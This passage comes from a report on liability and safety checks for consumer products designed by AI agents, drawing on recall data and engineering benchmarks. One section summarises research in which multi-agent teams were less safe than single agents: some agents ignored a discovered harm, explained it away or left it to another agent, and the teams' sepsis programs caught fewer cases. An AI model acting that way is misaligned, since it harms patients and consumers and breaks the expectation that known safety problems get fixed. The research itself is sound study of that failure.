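| Separate importer | Has a manufacturer's safety duties in the US, and must check the product before sale in the EU | Who the importer is when a factory posts single dryers to buyers |
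| Factory | Counts as a manufacturer because it built the dryer | How far it can blame the design it received |
| Warehouse or marketplace | Has listing and takedown duties in the EU if it runs a marketplace | Whether the Amazon judgment survives an appeal, and which other companies it covers |
| Agent's supplier | Has no product safety duties merely because it supplied the software | Whether it is liable for injuries from a bad design |

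The founder can't escape liability by saying that the agent chose the slim plug, because an agent is not a legal person and strict liability applies regardless of whose idea the defect was. The Consumer Federation of America's *From AI Chatbots to Fake Sellers* similarly says that businesses should not avoid responsibility for information just because AI generated it. This is a policy position, but it matches existing law for a founder who imports and sells the dryer.

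The factory has a better defense. Many American courts don't hold a contract manufacturer responsible for a flaw in the customer's design unless the flaw was so obvious that a competent factory would have refused the job. A factory that specializes in hair dryers would probably know what the bulky plug was for, but a general electronics workshop might not. If the factory's own agent accepted the order and no employee looked at the drawing, a court would have to decide what a competent factory should have noticed.

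Most of the uncertainty is about the company that supplies the agent. The case for holding it liable is that if anyone made the decision that caused the injury, it may have been the supplier. The founder may know nothing about electricity and may have approved a plan that never mentioned immersion. The supplier could also correct an agent that tends to leave out the protective plug, which would change every hair dryer the agent designs afterward, while a founder could correct only their own.

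The argument against holding an AI agent's supplier liable is that design software has always been a tool. If an engineer draws a weak bridge in a drafting program, nobody sues the program's maker. The founder chose to sell the dryer, received the profit and could have paid for a review. If suppliers had to pay for every bad product, they might design only low-risk products such as tote bags, or charge prices that only large companies could afford. This argument is more persuasive for a general chatbot than for a service that promises to take a product from an idea to a factory order.

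American courts have not settled whether software is a product under product liability law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. That case concerned harm from the software itself. A person shocked by the dryer would also have to show that a defect in the design agent caused the defect in the dryer, despite the approvals and factory work that came in between.

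The new European directive makes part of this easier. It counts software as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, so the maker of a defective agent could in principle be liable for an injury the agent causes. But the directive was written largely for software inside a product, such as the program that controls a robot vacuum cleaner. The design agent is not inside the hair dryer, and a court would have to decide whether a bad design made the agent itself defective.

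The directive also treats a digital manufacturing file as a product. The file contains the information needed to make a physical object by automatically controlling machinery, such as a 3D printer or a computer-controlled mill. If an agent produces such a file for the dryer's handle, and a flaw in it makes the handle overheat, the file itself may be a defective product. An ordinary drawing that a factory's engineers interpret probably wouldn't count. It is unclear who the file's manufacturer would be, since the supplier's software generated the file but the founder asked for it. No court has yet applied the directive to a case like this.

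Contracts affect who finally pays. A supplier's terms of service can make the user responsible for checking every design, which may prevent a founder from recovering the cost of a claim. But the person who received the electric shock never agreed to those terms, and the directive doesn't let a business exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. A supplier's advertising could matter too, because European courts assess a defect partly by the safety that people are entitled to expect, and how a company presents its product affects that expectation. A supplier that promised automatic compliance might find it hard to argue later that nobody should have relied on its agent for safety.

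Alibaba may have no safety duty, even though it is the company best placed to notice the slim plug. It supplies the agent that can design the dryer, the data that the idea came from and the marketplace where the agent finds a factory. It could compare every purchase order with a list of known hazards before sending it. But a US distributor must receive the products, and a company that only passes on an order never receives the hair dryers, so the Amazon judgment probably doesn't apply to it. Everful, by contrast, ships the goods that its agents find, and would struggle to argue that it "solely" stores and transports them.

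## At what stage dangerous products go wrong

A checkpoint can catch only a fault that already exists, so each of the four proposals depends on an assumption about where dangerous faults arise: the brief, the design, the factory or the listing. Recall records are the best evidence of where they arise, but nearly all of these records concern products that people designed, so they apply to agents only by analogy.

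### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The United States had 542 recalls and unilateral warnings in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and the recalls covered roughly 26 million items (CPSC, 2026). Mays (2026) counted 422 recalls in *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, which leaves about 120 warnings. The size of the increase from 2024 is less clear, because the agency's figure of 32% implies about 411 notices that year, but CPSC (2025) had earlier reported 369.

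The agency reported China's share in September 2025, when the year's count stood at 376. Nearly 66% of those notices involved products from China, up from just under half in 2024. Almost 92% of the Chinese products had ties to online platforms such as Amazon, Walmart.com and Temu. The second percentage applies only to the Chinese products, so the share of all notices that involved both China and an online platform is:

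0.66 × 0.92 ≈ 0.61

The total share for online platforms must be at least that high, since products from other countries also sell online.

The CPSC announced 289 recalls in the first half of 2026, up from 210 a year earlier. This was the highest half-year total in 29 years, according to Risk & Insurance's *Product Units in Recalls Surge 346% in the H1 2025* (2026), which reports figures from the claims company Sedgwick. The recalls covered 27.03 million items, but two recalls of grill brushes accounted for 13.4 million of them.

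European authorities posted 4,671 Safety Gate alerts in 2025, up 13% on 2024 and more than double the number in 2022. The European Commission's *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (2026) gives the leading products and risks:

| Product | Share of alerts | Risk | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | 36% | Dangerous chemicals | 53% |
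| Toys | 16% | Injuries | 14% |
| Electrical appliances and equipment | 11% | Choking | 9% |
| Everything else | 37% | Everything else | 24% |

Almost eight in ten of the cosmetics alerts concerned one synthetic fragrance, BMHCA, so it accounted for about 28% of all alerts. According to Spielwarenmesse's *EU records highest number of product safety alerts in over 20 years*, 43% of the reported products came from China. Sedgwick (2026) counted 7,115 recall events in Europe in the first half of 2026, 7.9% fewer than a year earlier, but its index also covers other sectors, so the figure isn't comparable with Safety Gate's.

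### What the counts leave out

These totals partly measure how hard the authorities looked. In 2025 the CPSC sent about 50% more takedown notices to online marketplaces than in 2024, and it increased its number of port inspectors by 12%. Recalls for swallowing hazards rose from five in the first half of 2025 to 46 in the first half of 2026, and about 28 of the 46 involved coin or button batteries. The increase is more likely to come from much more active enforcement of Reese's Law, the statute behind the coin-cell rule, than from products becoming nine times as dangerous to swallow in a year.

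The figures for China have the same weakness. Chinese goods make up about a third of the imports that the CPSC regulates but more than three-quarters of the violations it has found since 2017. The agency says it targets suspect shipments from China. If three-quarters of its checks were on Chinese goods, three-quarters of the violations it found would come from China even if Chinese and other goods broke the rules equally often. Chinese goods may well break the rules more often too, but these figures can't separate the two effects.

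ITIF, a Washington think tank, thinks the CPSC isn't looking hard enough at Chinese platforms. Its *CPSC Is Tough on Chinese Factories* (2026) notes that only a small fraction of recent notices involved listings on these platforms, though Temu and Shein were the two most downloaded shopping apps in the United States in 2025. It also cites tests by the Toy Association, a trade group, in which more than 70% of toys from the two sites failed at least one laboratory test. The association's members compete with those sellers, and a few badly chosen toys could raise the failure rate considerably. But if ITIF is right, Chinese platforms have a low recall count because the agency hasn't looked hard enough at them.

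The counts also don't account for how many products were sold. A category with 50 recalls might be more dangerous than one with 10, or it might sell ten times as many products. One of the few published rates comes from The Toy Association, which says recalls typically cover 0.003% of the three billion toys Americans buy each year, or 90,000 toys. One recall in June 2026 covered 70,410 toys with strings that could reach a child's throat, so the association's rate seems too low to rely on.

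Each notice counts once, whatever the harm. The 2025 total includes a recall of more than five million above-ground pools after at least nine toddlers had drowned. A November 2026 recall of about 162 youth all-terrain vehicles adds just as much to a count of notices. Notices also usually describe the hazard but not how it got into the product, so readers have to work out case by case at what stage the product went wrong.

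### Design faults and factory faults

In August 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys made in China, and its chief executive blamed suppliers for breaking the rules. Bapuji and Beamish (2007), in *Toy Recalls*, checked whether factories were generally to blame. They read the notices for 550 American toy recalls since 1988 and sorted them by type of fault. A design fault makes a toy unsafe wherever it is made. Their examples include small parts that come off, long strings, and gaps that trap a child's fingers. A manufacturing fault arises when a factory makes a sound design badly, for example with lead paint or a faulty circuit.

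They attributed 420 of the recalls (76.4%) to design and 54 (about 10%) to manufacturing. Most of the others had too little information to classify. Of the 70 recalls involving injuries, 51 were for design faults and six for manufacturing faults, although the injury count excludes lead poisoning, which takes longer to appear. Even in Mattel's case, close to 90% of the toys had small, powerful magnets that a child could remove, and the magnets were part of Mattel's own design. The rest had lead paint, which was the factory's fault.

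*Toy Recalls and China* (Beamish and Bapuji, 2008) compares recalls with imports, which most recall statistics don't do. By value, about 1% of the toys imported from China in 2006 were recalled for design faults, and 0.05% for manufacturing faults.

Four people classified the notices independently and agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But this shows only that they applied the same rules. If the wheels fell off the pull-along duck because a worker ran low on glue, the notice might state only that small parts can detach, and coders following these rules would probably call that a design fault. Bapuji and Beamish classify such cases this way because a company can avoid glued-on eyes by embroidering them. However, someone deciding whether to inspect drawings or finished ducks would want the missing glue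 counted as a manufacturing fault.

Even if every unclassified recall was due to a factory fault, design and factory faults would be equally common only if the coders had misclassified about 145 of the 420 design recalls. That would be a large error, but it is possible, because choking and swallowing hazards made up most toy recalls over the years. Design faults still seem to be common, but the exact ratio of design to factory faults seems unreliable.

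Later research on medical devices gives smaller shares for design. A 2010 analysis by the Battelle Memorial Institute, which *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* summarizes, attributed about half of device recalls to design, 29% to manufacturing and 6% to labeling. In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, design caused nearly 30% of recalls but more than half of those in the FDA's most serious class. Among devices that reached the market because they resembled an existing one, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* attributes 22% of recalls to device and software design combined.

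Part of the difference comes from the categories, because the FDA chooses a root cause for each device recall from a long list of overlapping labels. What Bapuji and Beamish would call a design fault might appear there under "component design" or "labeling design". The compulsory design reviews for medical devices may also have lowered design's share of device recalls, but the products and methods differ too much to tell.

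None of these studies has a category for mistakes in the brief, so if a company forgets that a safety rule applies, the result appears in the data as a design fault. The closest figure for the listing is Battelle's 6% for labeling, but that comes from products that doctors usually choose. A seller can change a hair dryer's sales page in a minute, and nobody seems to have counted how often such changes make a safe product dangerous.

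Products with design faults also seem to stay on sale and in use longer. In *Parents should do research on toy recalls before buying Christmas gifts*, Muralidharan describes a study of 833 toy recalls between 1988 and 2018, which found that when the hazard was severe, companies took longer to recall a toy with a design fault than one with a manufacturing fault. Muralidharan suggests that a company can recall a badly made toy quickly because the public will blame the overseas factory, but will want a long investigation before it admits that its own design was dangerous.

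### Broken rules and injured people

A program that checks designs against written rules can help only if dangerous products tend to break those rules. According to Mays, 208 of the 422 US recalls in 2025 (49%) cited a broken federal requirement. Between 2016 and 2020, the share was about 14%.

The share of recalls that cite a broken mandatory rule also varies widely between countries, and it reflects the law and the regulator as much as the products. *Hazardous children's products on the Australian and US market 2011–2017* (Niven, Mathews and colleagues, 2020) compared 668 American recalls with 652 Australian ones. Choking was the leading hazard in both countries, but 23% of the American notices cited a broken mandatory rule, against 62% of the Australian ones. For toys alone, the figures were 9% and 69%. Australian law put no general duty on businesses to supply safe products, which may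 explain why Australian recalls depended so heavily on specific rules.

The 208 American recalls for broken rules in 2025 came with reports of only two minor injuries and no deaths. Mays thinks this shows that stricter enforcement removes dangerous products before they hurt people. The low count could also mean that most injuries come from products that break no federal rule, in which case a perfect rule checker would prevent few of them. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because the CPSC can act on a laboratory result when a product breaks a rule, but often learns about other hazards because somebody has been hurt. Recalls for broken rules would therefore come with fewer reported injuries than other recalls even if the products were equally dangerous.

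The latest notices show the same pattern on a small scale. In early December 2026, CPSC's *Recalls & Product Safety Warnings* listed the ten newest recalls and the ten newest warnings, and 15 of those 20 notices cite a broken federal requirement. The page flags injuries for only one of the 20, a warning about full-face snorkel masks that can make breathing difficult. That warning cites no rule.

Of the 30 deaths that Niven and colleagues found in the American notices, 11 came from dressers tipping over. At the time, only a voluntary standard covered dresser stability. The STURDY Act, which Mays lists among the newer laws that sellers often break, has since led to a mandatory one. In 2015 a program that checked only mandatory rules would have passed a dresser that could kill a child, but today it should reject that dresser if its list of rules is up to date.

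### Seven ways for a product to go wrong

The examples below come from recent recalls, warnings and alerts. Assigning each to a stage takes some guesswork.

| What went wrong | Example | Where the fault probably entered |
|---|---|---|
| A protective feature is missing | Power strips without overcurrent protection | Design |
| Nobody applied a mandatory standard | Dressers that tip over | Brief, if the requirement list omitted the standard |
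| The rules changed | Cosmetics containing BMHCA | Brief, or later if the law changed after production began |
| Similar products share a fault | Infant cushions with too steep a slope | Brief or design, through imitation |
| No rule covers the hazard | Stirrups that can trap a child's foot | Design |
| A factory or its supplier made a mistake | Craft sand that may contain asbestos | Factory |
| The product is safe only in some uses | Mattresses that don't fit every play yard | Listing |

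The power strips, from a brand called CCCEI, appear in a March 2026 list in Product Safety Letter. They lacked overcurrent protection, which cuts the power when appliances draw more current than the wires can safely carry. Someone who plugs in a lamp and a phone charger will never notice that it's missing. The strips stayed on Amazon from April 2024 to January 2026. A check of the parts list would have found the fault, unless the factory left out a breaker that the design included. On December 3, 2026, the CPSC also announced a recall of about 1,000 hair dryer brushes that lacked immersion protection, which the agent left out of the imaginary travel dryer.

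A program could check a dresser's stability with fairly simple arithmetic. Take a dresser that weighs 30 kilograms, with its weight acting 20 centimeters behind the front feet. A 25-kilogram child hangs from an open drawer, 30 centimeters in front of the feet. Multiplying each weight by its distance gives:

Holding the dresser down: 30 × 20 = 600

Tipping it over: 25 × 30 = 750

In this example, the dresser falls on the child. A 10-kilogram block at the back, 40 centimeters behind the front feet, would add 400 kilogram-centimeters to the moment holding the dresser up, enough to keep it upright. These numbers are invented, and a real test specifies more strictly which drawers are open and what they contain. But CPSC's *Yuyitop Recalls Aitjunz 8-Drawer Dressers* describes much the same fix, a free kit of counterweight blocks for owners. The design could have included the blocks if somebody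 had listed the standard as a requirement.

Designers can easily overlook a rule that seems to belong to another kind of product. According to CPSC's *Recall List*, the tool company Hultafors recalled calipers, angle locators, calculators and lighted portfolios in November 2026 because children could easily reach the button batteries. Someone listing requirements for a carpenter's caliper will think of accuracy and durability long before child safety. The notice doesn't include the reason Hultafors missed the rule.

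A rule change can also make an existing product illegal. The EU banned BMHCA in 2022, so a shampoo that was legal in 2020 could become illegal with the same recipe. By 2025 the ban was three years old, and many of that year's BMHCA alerts probably involved old stock or sellers who had never checked the current list. The data don't distinguish between the two. More recently, the EU banned TPO, a chemical in some nail polish, in 2025, and authorities posted the first alerts that same year. A check at design release in 2023 would have correctly approved a polish containing TPO, but someone would have had to check it again before selling it in late 2025.

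Copying can spread one fault across many sellers. On December 3, 2026, the CPSC issued three separate warnings about infant support cushions in almost the same words. Each cushion sloped more than the permitted 10 degrees, which can suffocate a baby, and had straps that could strangle one. In November the agency had issued three notices about adult bed rails that could trap a person against the mattress. One factory may have supplied several of the sellers, or their designers may have copied one another.

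A copy can also lose a safety feature that the original had. In 2025 the CPSC acted against imitation hair dryers that could electrocute their users and counterfeit Labubu dolls that could choke a child. A photograph of a good hair dryer doesn't show the circuit inside the plug that prevents electrocution, so someone who works from the photograph may produce a copy that looks the same to a buyer but lacks that circuit.

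The riding brand LeMieux recalled 752 of the stirrups, which have an arm that opens in a fall to free the rider's foot. But the post supporting the arm and the size of the opening can together trap the foot even after the arm has opened. The recall notice cites no broken standard, so a program with a list of rules would have had nothing to compare the stirrups with. To find the hazard, someone would have had to picture a child falling sideways off a pony.

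Asbestos in craft sand is the clearest case of a fault that came from the raw material rather than the design. The British toy company Addo Play recalled several children's kits in March 2026, one of which had been on sale since August 2023. A review of the drawings could not have caught the asbestos. In other cases, the stage is harder to identify. According to ConsumerAffairs, Huffy recalled nearly 25,000 ride-on toys because of improper wiring, after 20 reports of smoke or fire and five minor burns. Workers may have connected the wires badly, or the wiring diagram may have been wrong.

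The play yard mattresses show that a seller's instructions can make a product dangerous. The CPSC warned in November 2026 that the mattresses might not fit certain play yards, leaving a gap that could trap a baby. It exempted mattresses used in one compatible model. Whether a mattress is acceptable or potentially deadly therefore depends on the play yard, and buyers rely mostly on the listing to know which ones it fits. An agent that changed the description to "fits most play yards" could create the hazard without changing the design.

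The CPSC's notices identify the product and the hazard but not who or what designed the product, so we can't tell from the statistics whether an agent's design has already been recalled or how common such recalls are. By analogy, agents will probably add most to the faults that come from imitation. An agent that starts with best-selling products and their reviews has the same outside view as the person copying the photograph. If someone gives it a current list of legal requirements, it might keep up with changes in the law better than a busy founder, but neither could see asbestos in a bag of sand.

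### Why sales data hide rare injuries

A product can sell well for years with a serious fault because injuries are rare. Suppose one in every 20,000 units of a toy injures a child. After 10,000 sales, the expected number of injuries is half of one. The chance that there have been none at all is:

(1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

So 61% of the time, the seller of a dangerous toy would have 10,000 sales and a perfect record. The chance falls slowly as sales rise:

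| Units sold | Chance of no injury |
|---|---|
| 500 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 61% |
| 20,000 | 37% |
| 60,000 | 5% |

A seller whose product has sold 10,000 units without an injury can rule out only fairly high injury rates. If the true rate were one in 3,300, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries, so the seller can be reasonably confident that the rate is lower than that. But the seller can't tell whether it is one in 20,000 or one in a million.

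Real products have rates in this range. CPSC (2026) lists three reports of choking or breathing trouble among the 70,410 string toys recalled in June 2026, or about one per 23,500 toys. At that rate, there is a 65% chance that 10,000 sales would produce no reports. The true rate of harm was probably higher, since some parents whose child chokes on a string will throw the toy away without reporting it.

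Product reviews make the problem worse. If only one injured buyer in ten mentions the injury in a review, an agent reading the reviews after 10,000 sales would find no report of an injury 95% of the time. Minor annoyances show up far more often. If one buyer in 50 complains that a hair dryer's shock-protection plug is bulky, the same 10,000 sales produce 200 complaints about the plug, and the reviews probably won't mention the electrocutions it prevents.

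Small batches make the harm even harder to notice. If 20 founders each order 500 copies of nearly the same toy, each founder has about a 2.5% chance of ever hearing of an injury, though there is a 39% chance that at least one child has been hurt. If a founder does hear of one, it will look like a freak accident. Only someone who can see that the 20 toys are nearly the same could connect the reports. Even a single seller can take a long time to sell enough units for a pattern to show. Ouspt's full-face snorkel masks, which the CPSC warned about in March 2026, sold about 84,000 units on Amazon over seven years, or roughly 12,000 a year.

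## Whether AI systems find and apply the right standards

About half of the US recalls in 2025 cited a violation of a federal requirement, so a program that reliably checked designs against those requirements could stop many dangerous products. It would have to find every rule that applies to a product and apply each one correctly, and a system can be good at one of these tasks but bad at the other.

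Suppose an agent designs a rabbit-shaped bedside lamp for six-year-olds. A small laser projects green stars onto the ceiling, and the remote control runs on a coin cell. The lamp must meet limits on lead because it is for children, and the remote needs a battery door that a child can't open. The laser must comply with a rule from the FDA, which most people associate with food and medicines.

If the agent lists the laser rule but uses the wrong power limit, an engineer can find the mistake in the log, which will contain the test, the result and the limit. But if the agent never lists the rule, it doesn't run the test, and because the lamp passes all the others, its report looks just like the report on a safe lamp.

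Even a low miss rate matters when several rules apply. If there are eight rules for the lamp, and the agent has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the chance that its list is complete is:

0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

About a third of such lists would lack at least one rule. With a 99% chance per rule, about 8% would.

### What the engineering benchmarks measure

Most engineering benchmarks test whether a model can meet a specification someone else wrote. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 design tasks from nine fields, including structures, robotics, control systems and computer chips. The model proposes a design, simulation software or another program tests it, and a script awards points for each requirement it meets.

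Twelve models had three attempts at each task. OpenAI's o3 did best, with designs that met every requirement 34.4% of the time. On the seven mechanical tasks, no model passed more than 28.6% of the time, and none passed any of the five analog chip tasks. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so these scores are a baseline and don't show what current models can do.

The task descriptions in Guo and colleagues' benchmark state the goals and the limits. A language model checked whether each description contained enough information to solve the problem, and the researchers worked with the contributor to fill any gaps. This makes the benchmark fair, but it also means the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can discover that a rule exists, as it would have to with the laser rule for the rabbit lamp. Luo and colleagues' study of beams and frames has the same limitation, because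 the researchers had already chosen the building code.

Newer models have improved quickly at computer-aided design (CAD), the 3D modeling that engineers use to define parts. The first version of *BenchCAD*, a benchmark for this skill, contains 17,900 parts in 106 families. Experts based 52 of the families on specification tables from ISO and other standards bodies. But these tables cover things like bolt dimensions, which are standardized so that one factory's bolt fits another factory's nut. A model could reproduce every part without knowing safety requirements such as the legal limit for lead in paint.

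*AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that models were approaching 100% on BenchCAD by September 2026. Version 2.0, which tests whether models can rebuild parts and assemblies in 3D and work out which connections run across a circuit board, left more room for improvement. OpenAI reported an average score of 0.594 for GPT-6 Astra, even with maximum thinking time, and 0.875 for a newer internal model, according to the Dutch news report *OpenAI zet zijn AI in voor hardwareontwerp* (WATTBA, 2026). OpenAI called this an early sign of progress and said that design is only one part of an engineer's job.

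Version 2.1 followed in November. *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the core test has 100 cases across six kinds of task, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 on the standard setup. With Anthropic's own tools, which let the model inspect and revise its work, it scored 0.835. The previous model, Fable 5.1, scored 0.444 with the same tools. Scores from different versions or different tools aren't comparable, so these figures can't show whether Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's.

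None of these scores measures safety. When a model's task is to rebuild a part, a faithful copy earns full marks even if the original is dangerous, such as a rattle small enough to lodge in a baby's throat.

The progress also extends to working hardware. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, all of which worked without fixes to their circuits. A little over a year earlier, the models Anthropic tested couldn't reliably lay out a circuit board. But even when a circuit works, the rules that apply to the product can depend on who it is sold to. The virtual pet would need outside laboratory tests if a company sold it to eight-year-olds, but not if the company sold it only to adults.

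### Finding the rule

The most direct study of how well AI systems find the right standards concerns medical devices. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *Standard Applicability Judgment and Cross-jurisdictional Reasoning*, collected more than 3,900 standards and regulations from the United States and China. They also prepared 105 product descriptions, and experts labeled standards for each one as mandatory, recommended or not applicable.

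The system first searches the collection for the standards closest in meaning to the description. A language model such as GPT-4 then reads each candidate, chooses one of the three labels and gives a reason. The first five search results included 87% of the relevant standards, and the system's labels were right 73% of the time.

Current models would probably choose better labels. But even a perfect model can't label a standard that the search didn't retrieve, so the 13% that the search missed may be the more serious problem. This kind of search is also likely to do worst on the rules that designers overlook. For example, Hultafors had to recall its carpenter's calipers because of their batteries, but a description of a caliper resembles a standard for measuring tools much more than it resembles a rule about children swallowing batteries. Searching separately for each item in the parts list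 would help, since the word "battery" would match the battery rule whatever the product is.

The label is also hard to choose from a standard's wording alone. Han and colleagues told the model to look for words such as "shall", "must" and "should". In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). But a voluntary standard for camping stools can also be full of "shall", which binds only those who have to follow the standard or choose to. A European standard gains its legal effect when the EU's Official Journal cites it, so an agent that reads only the standard can't tell its status. Han and colleagues recognize that keyword matching alone can't decide whether a standard applies.

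The accuracy figure also gives every error the same weight. If an agent wrongly marks a voluntary standard as mandatory, the founder wastes some money on a test, but if it marks the American toy standard as only recommended, the founder may sell a toy that chokes someone.

In *RECALL-MM*, Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could identify the hazards of consumer products, rather than the rules that apply to them. They collected 6,874 CPSC recalls from 2000 to 2024 and had GPT-4o describe the photograph of each product. A language model then read only the description and picked every hazard that might apply from a fixed list. An answer counted as correct if it included the hazard in the recall notice.

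The model was correct for 73% of the recalls. It did best on choking and crashes, at more than 90% each, and worst on poisoning, at 32%. It rarely predicted poisoning for children's toys, though many toy recalls were for that reason. Lead paint looks like any other paint, but a requirement list could help because the lead limit applies to every painted toy.

The scoring didn't penalize extra guesses, so a model that picked every hazard for every product would have scored 100%. The data contained only recalled products, so Bolanos and colleagues couldn't measure how often the model would raise false alarms about safe ones. Knowing the correct hazard also isn't enough to identify the rule that applies. Their choking category, for example, includes any violation of the federal toy standard, which also covers magnets, noise and much else.

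Other research is less directly relevant. *SafeLawBench* (2025) tests language models on legal questions about safety, but its consumer category covers common nuisances and consumer rights. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 publications on industrial agents. Three-quarters of the systems were prototypes or in early validation, and only 9.1% of the publications had evidence related to real deployment. The most common complaints included invented or unstable outputs and poor performance in situations the developers had not prepared for.

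No published benchmark appears to test whether a model can both find and apply the rules for a consumer product. Such a benchmark would give the model a product idea, then score its list of applicable rules and its check of the product against each one.

### Why the rules are hard to find and read

An agent that reads the free federal regulations can find the right safety standard without learning what it requires, because standards bodies sell many standards, often for between $50 and several hundred dollars each. For example, the federal toy rule is short and mostly requires toy makers to comply with ASTM F963, with a few changes. The detailed limits and test methods are in ASTM's document.

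If the rabbit lamp needs eight standards at $100 each, the founder would pay $800, about what a laboratory might charge to test a simple toy. A company that supplies design agents could license the standards once and spread the cost over all its users, if the standards bodies agreed.

Public access to standards is improving. In 2023, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org could post standards online once they had been adopted into law. The same group won a case at the EU's highest court in 2024 over access to four European standards, three of them for toys. ASTM and UL also let people read many adopted standards for free on their websites, but usually only on screen, and the terms of use may forbid copying or automated reading. An agent that can't open a standard has to rely on its training data, laboratory brochures and other people's summaries.

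Those summaries may describe an old edition. Six years of guides to the 2017 toy standard are still online, though the 2023 edition has replaced it. A model's training data may contain far more about the 2017 edition than about its replacement. Han and colleagues stored each standard's status and dates alongside its text, so a program can discard withdrawn versions as long as somebody keeps the records up to date.

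Even recent guides go out of date. *Standards and Safety* (2026), an overview for people who design particle accelerators, lists the Machinery Directive among the European laws that may affect their equipment. A new regulation is due to replace that directive in January 2027. An agent that relied on the guide in December 2026 could prepare documents for the directive when the product would need to meet the new regulation.

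One design can also fall under several laws. The guide names the pressure, machinery and low-voltage directives, out of more than 20, and the manufacturer has to show compliance with all that apply. A program can partly work out which ones apply from the drawing. For example, the energy stored in a pressure vessel depends on the pressure multiplied by the volume, and the low-voltage directive applies only within a stated range of voltages.

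The drawing doesn't show the age of the person who will use the rabbit lamp. The founder may call it "nursery decor" in the brief, either innocently or to avoid the rules for children's products. An agent could ask who will use the lamp, but it would have to judge whether the answer was believable. It could also list the tests for an adult's lamp and for a child's lamp, then show the founder which ones depend on the answer.

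A list of standards made for one country can be misleading in another. Han and colleagues note that a technical file approved in one country may fail in another, which means more paperwork or even a redesign. Equivalent standards can also differ in legal status. ASTM F963 is compulsory for toys in the United States, but the equivalent European standards are voluntary. An agent that marks a standard as "mandatory" therefore needs to record the country as well.

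### When no agent is responsible for the check

In an agentic pipeline, one agent may design the rabbit lamp, another may negotiate with factories and accept a stronger laser at the same price, and a third may write the sales page. Each could do its job properly without any of them checking whether the finished lamp is safe for a child's eyes.

Experiments on other kinds of work suggest that this is a real risk. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following the ethical rules their developers had trained them to follow. Agents that worked on a narrow part of the problem tended to overlook limits that applied to the whole.

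Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause by running five Claude models, alone and in teams, on two software projects and ten consulting proposals. One software project was a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The basic team had a project manager that divided the work and eight coders that each wrote one part.

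The instructions contained two goals that no program could meet together. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, the program had to treat at least 27 people, so even with no false alarms the lowest possible average was:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

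The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams mostly put less weight on safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

On the other software project, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on the next.

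The transcripts suggest why the sepsis teams did worse. In the runs with Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the assembled program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. Teams that discovered the problem were also less likely to fix it. Some agents ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of why people in a crowd may not help someone in an emergency.

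The researchers tried several changes to the team. The table gives the average results across the five models on the sepsis task. The last column shows how much of each gain remained after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

| Setup | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Gain left after the adjustment |
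|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with both the document and the lead | 32 points | 12 points |

The project manager made the safety lead, one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any agent's files. This made the team behave much more like a single agent. The most reliable approach on both software projects combined the lead with a safety document, in which the project manager set out the safety requirements for the whole system.

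Several seemingly sensible changes didn't reliably help. Agents reviewed one another's work, and in some runs the reviewers were told to look specifically for safety problems across the whole system. In others, every coder was told that it was personally responsible for safety. None of this closed the gap on the sepsis task. The group chat may have helped, but the gain could have been due to chance.

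The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker elsewhere. On the news recommender, testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. On the consulting proposals, Opus 4.1, an older model, showed the clearest gap, and an independent ethics lead more than closed it. Another Claude model read the sepsis transcripts and graded the proposals, so its blind spots could have affected the results. The study included no models from other companies.

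None of the tasks involved a physical product, so the results apply to the rabbit lamp only by analogy. They suggest that one agent should be responsible for the whole lamp's safety and have the power to change the design or stop the order. Like any design agent, it shouldn't be able to edit the legal limits.

On its own, the safety document seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more. A requirement list is a similar kind of document, so a pipeline could have a complete one in a shared folder and still send out a lamp that no agent has checked against it.

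A safety lead might not help with a rule it doesn't know about. The agents in the sepsis task knew the safety goal from the start, but a safety lead that has never heard of the laser rule won't know to test for it.

### A test using recalled products

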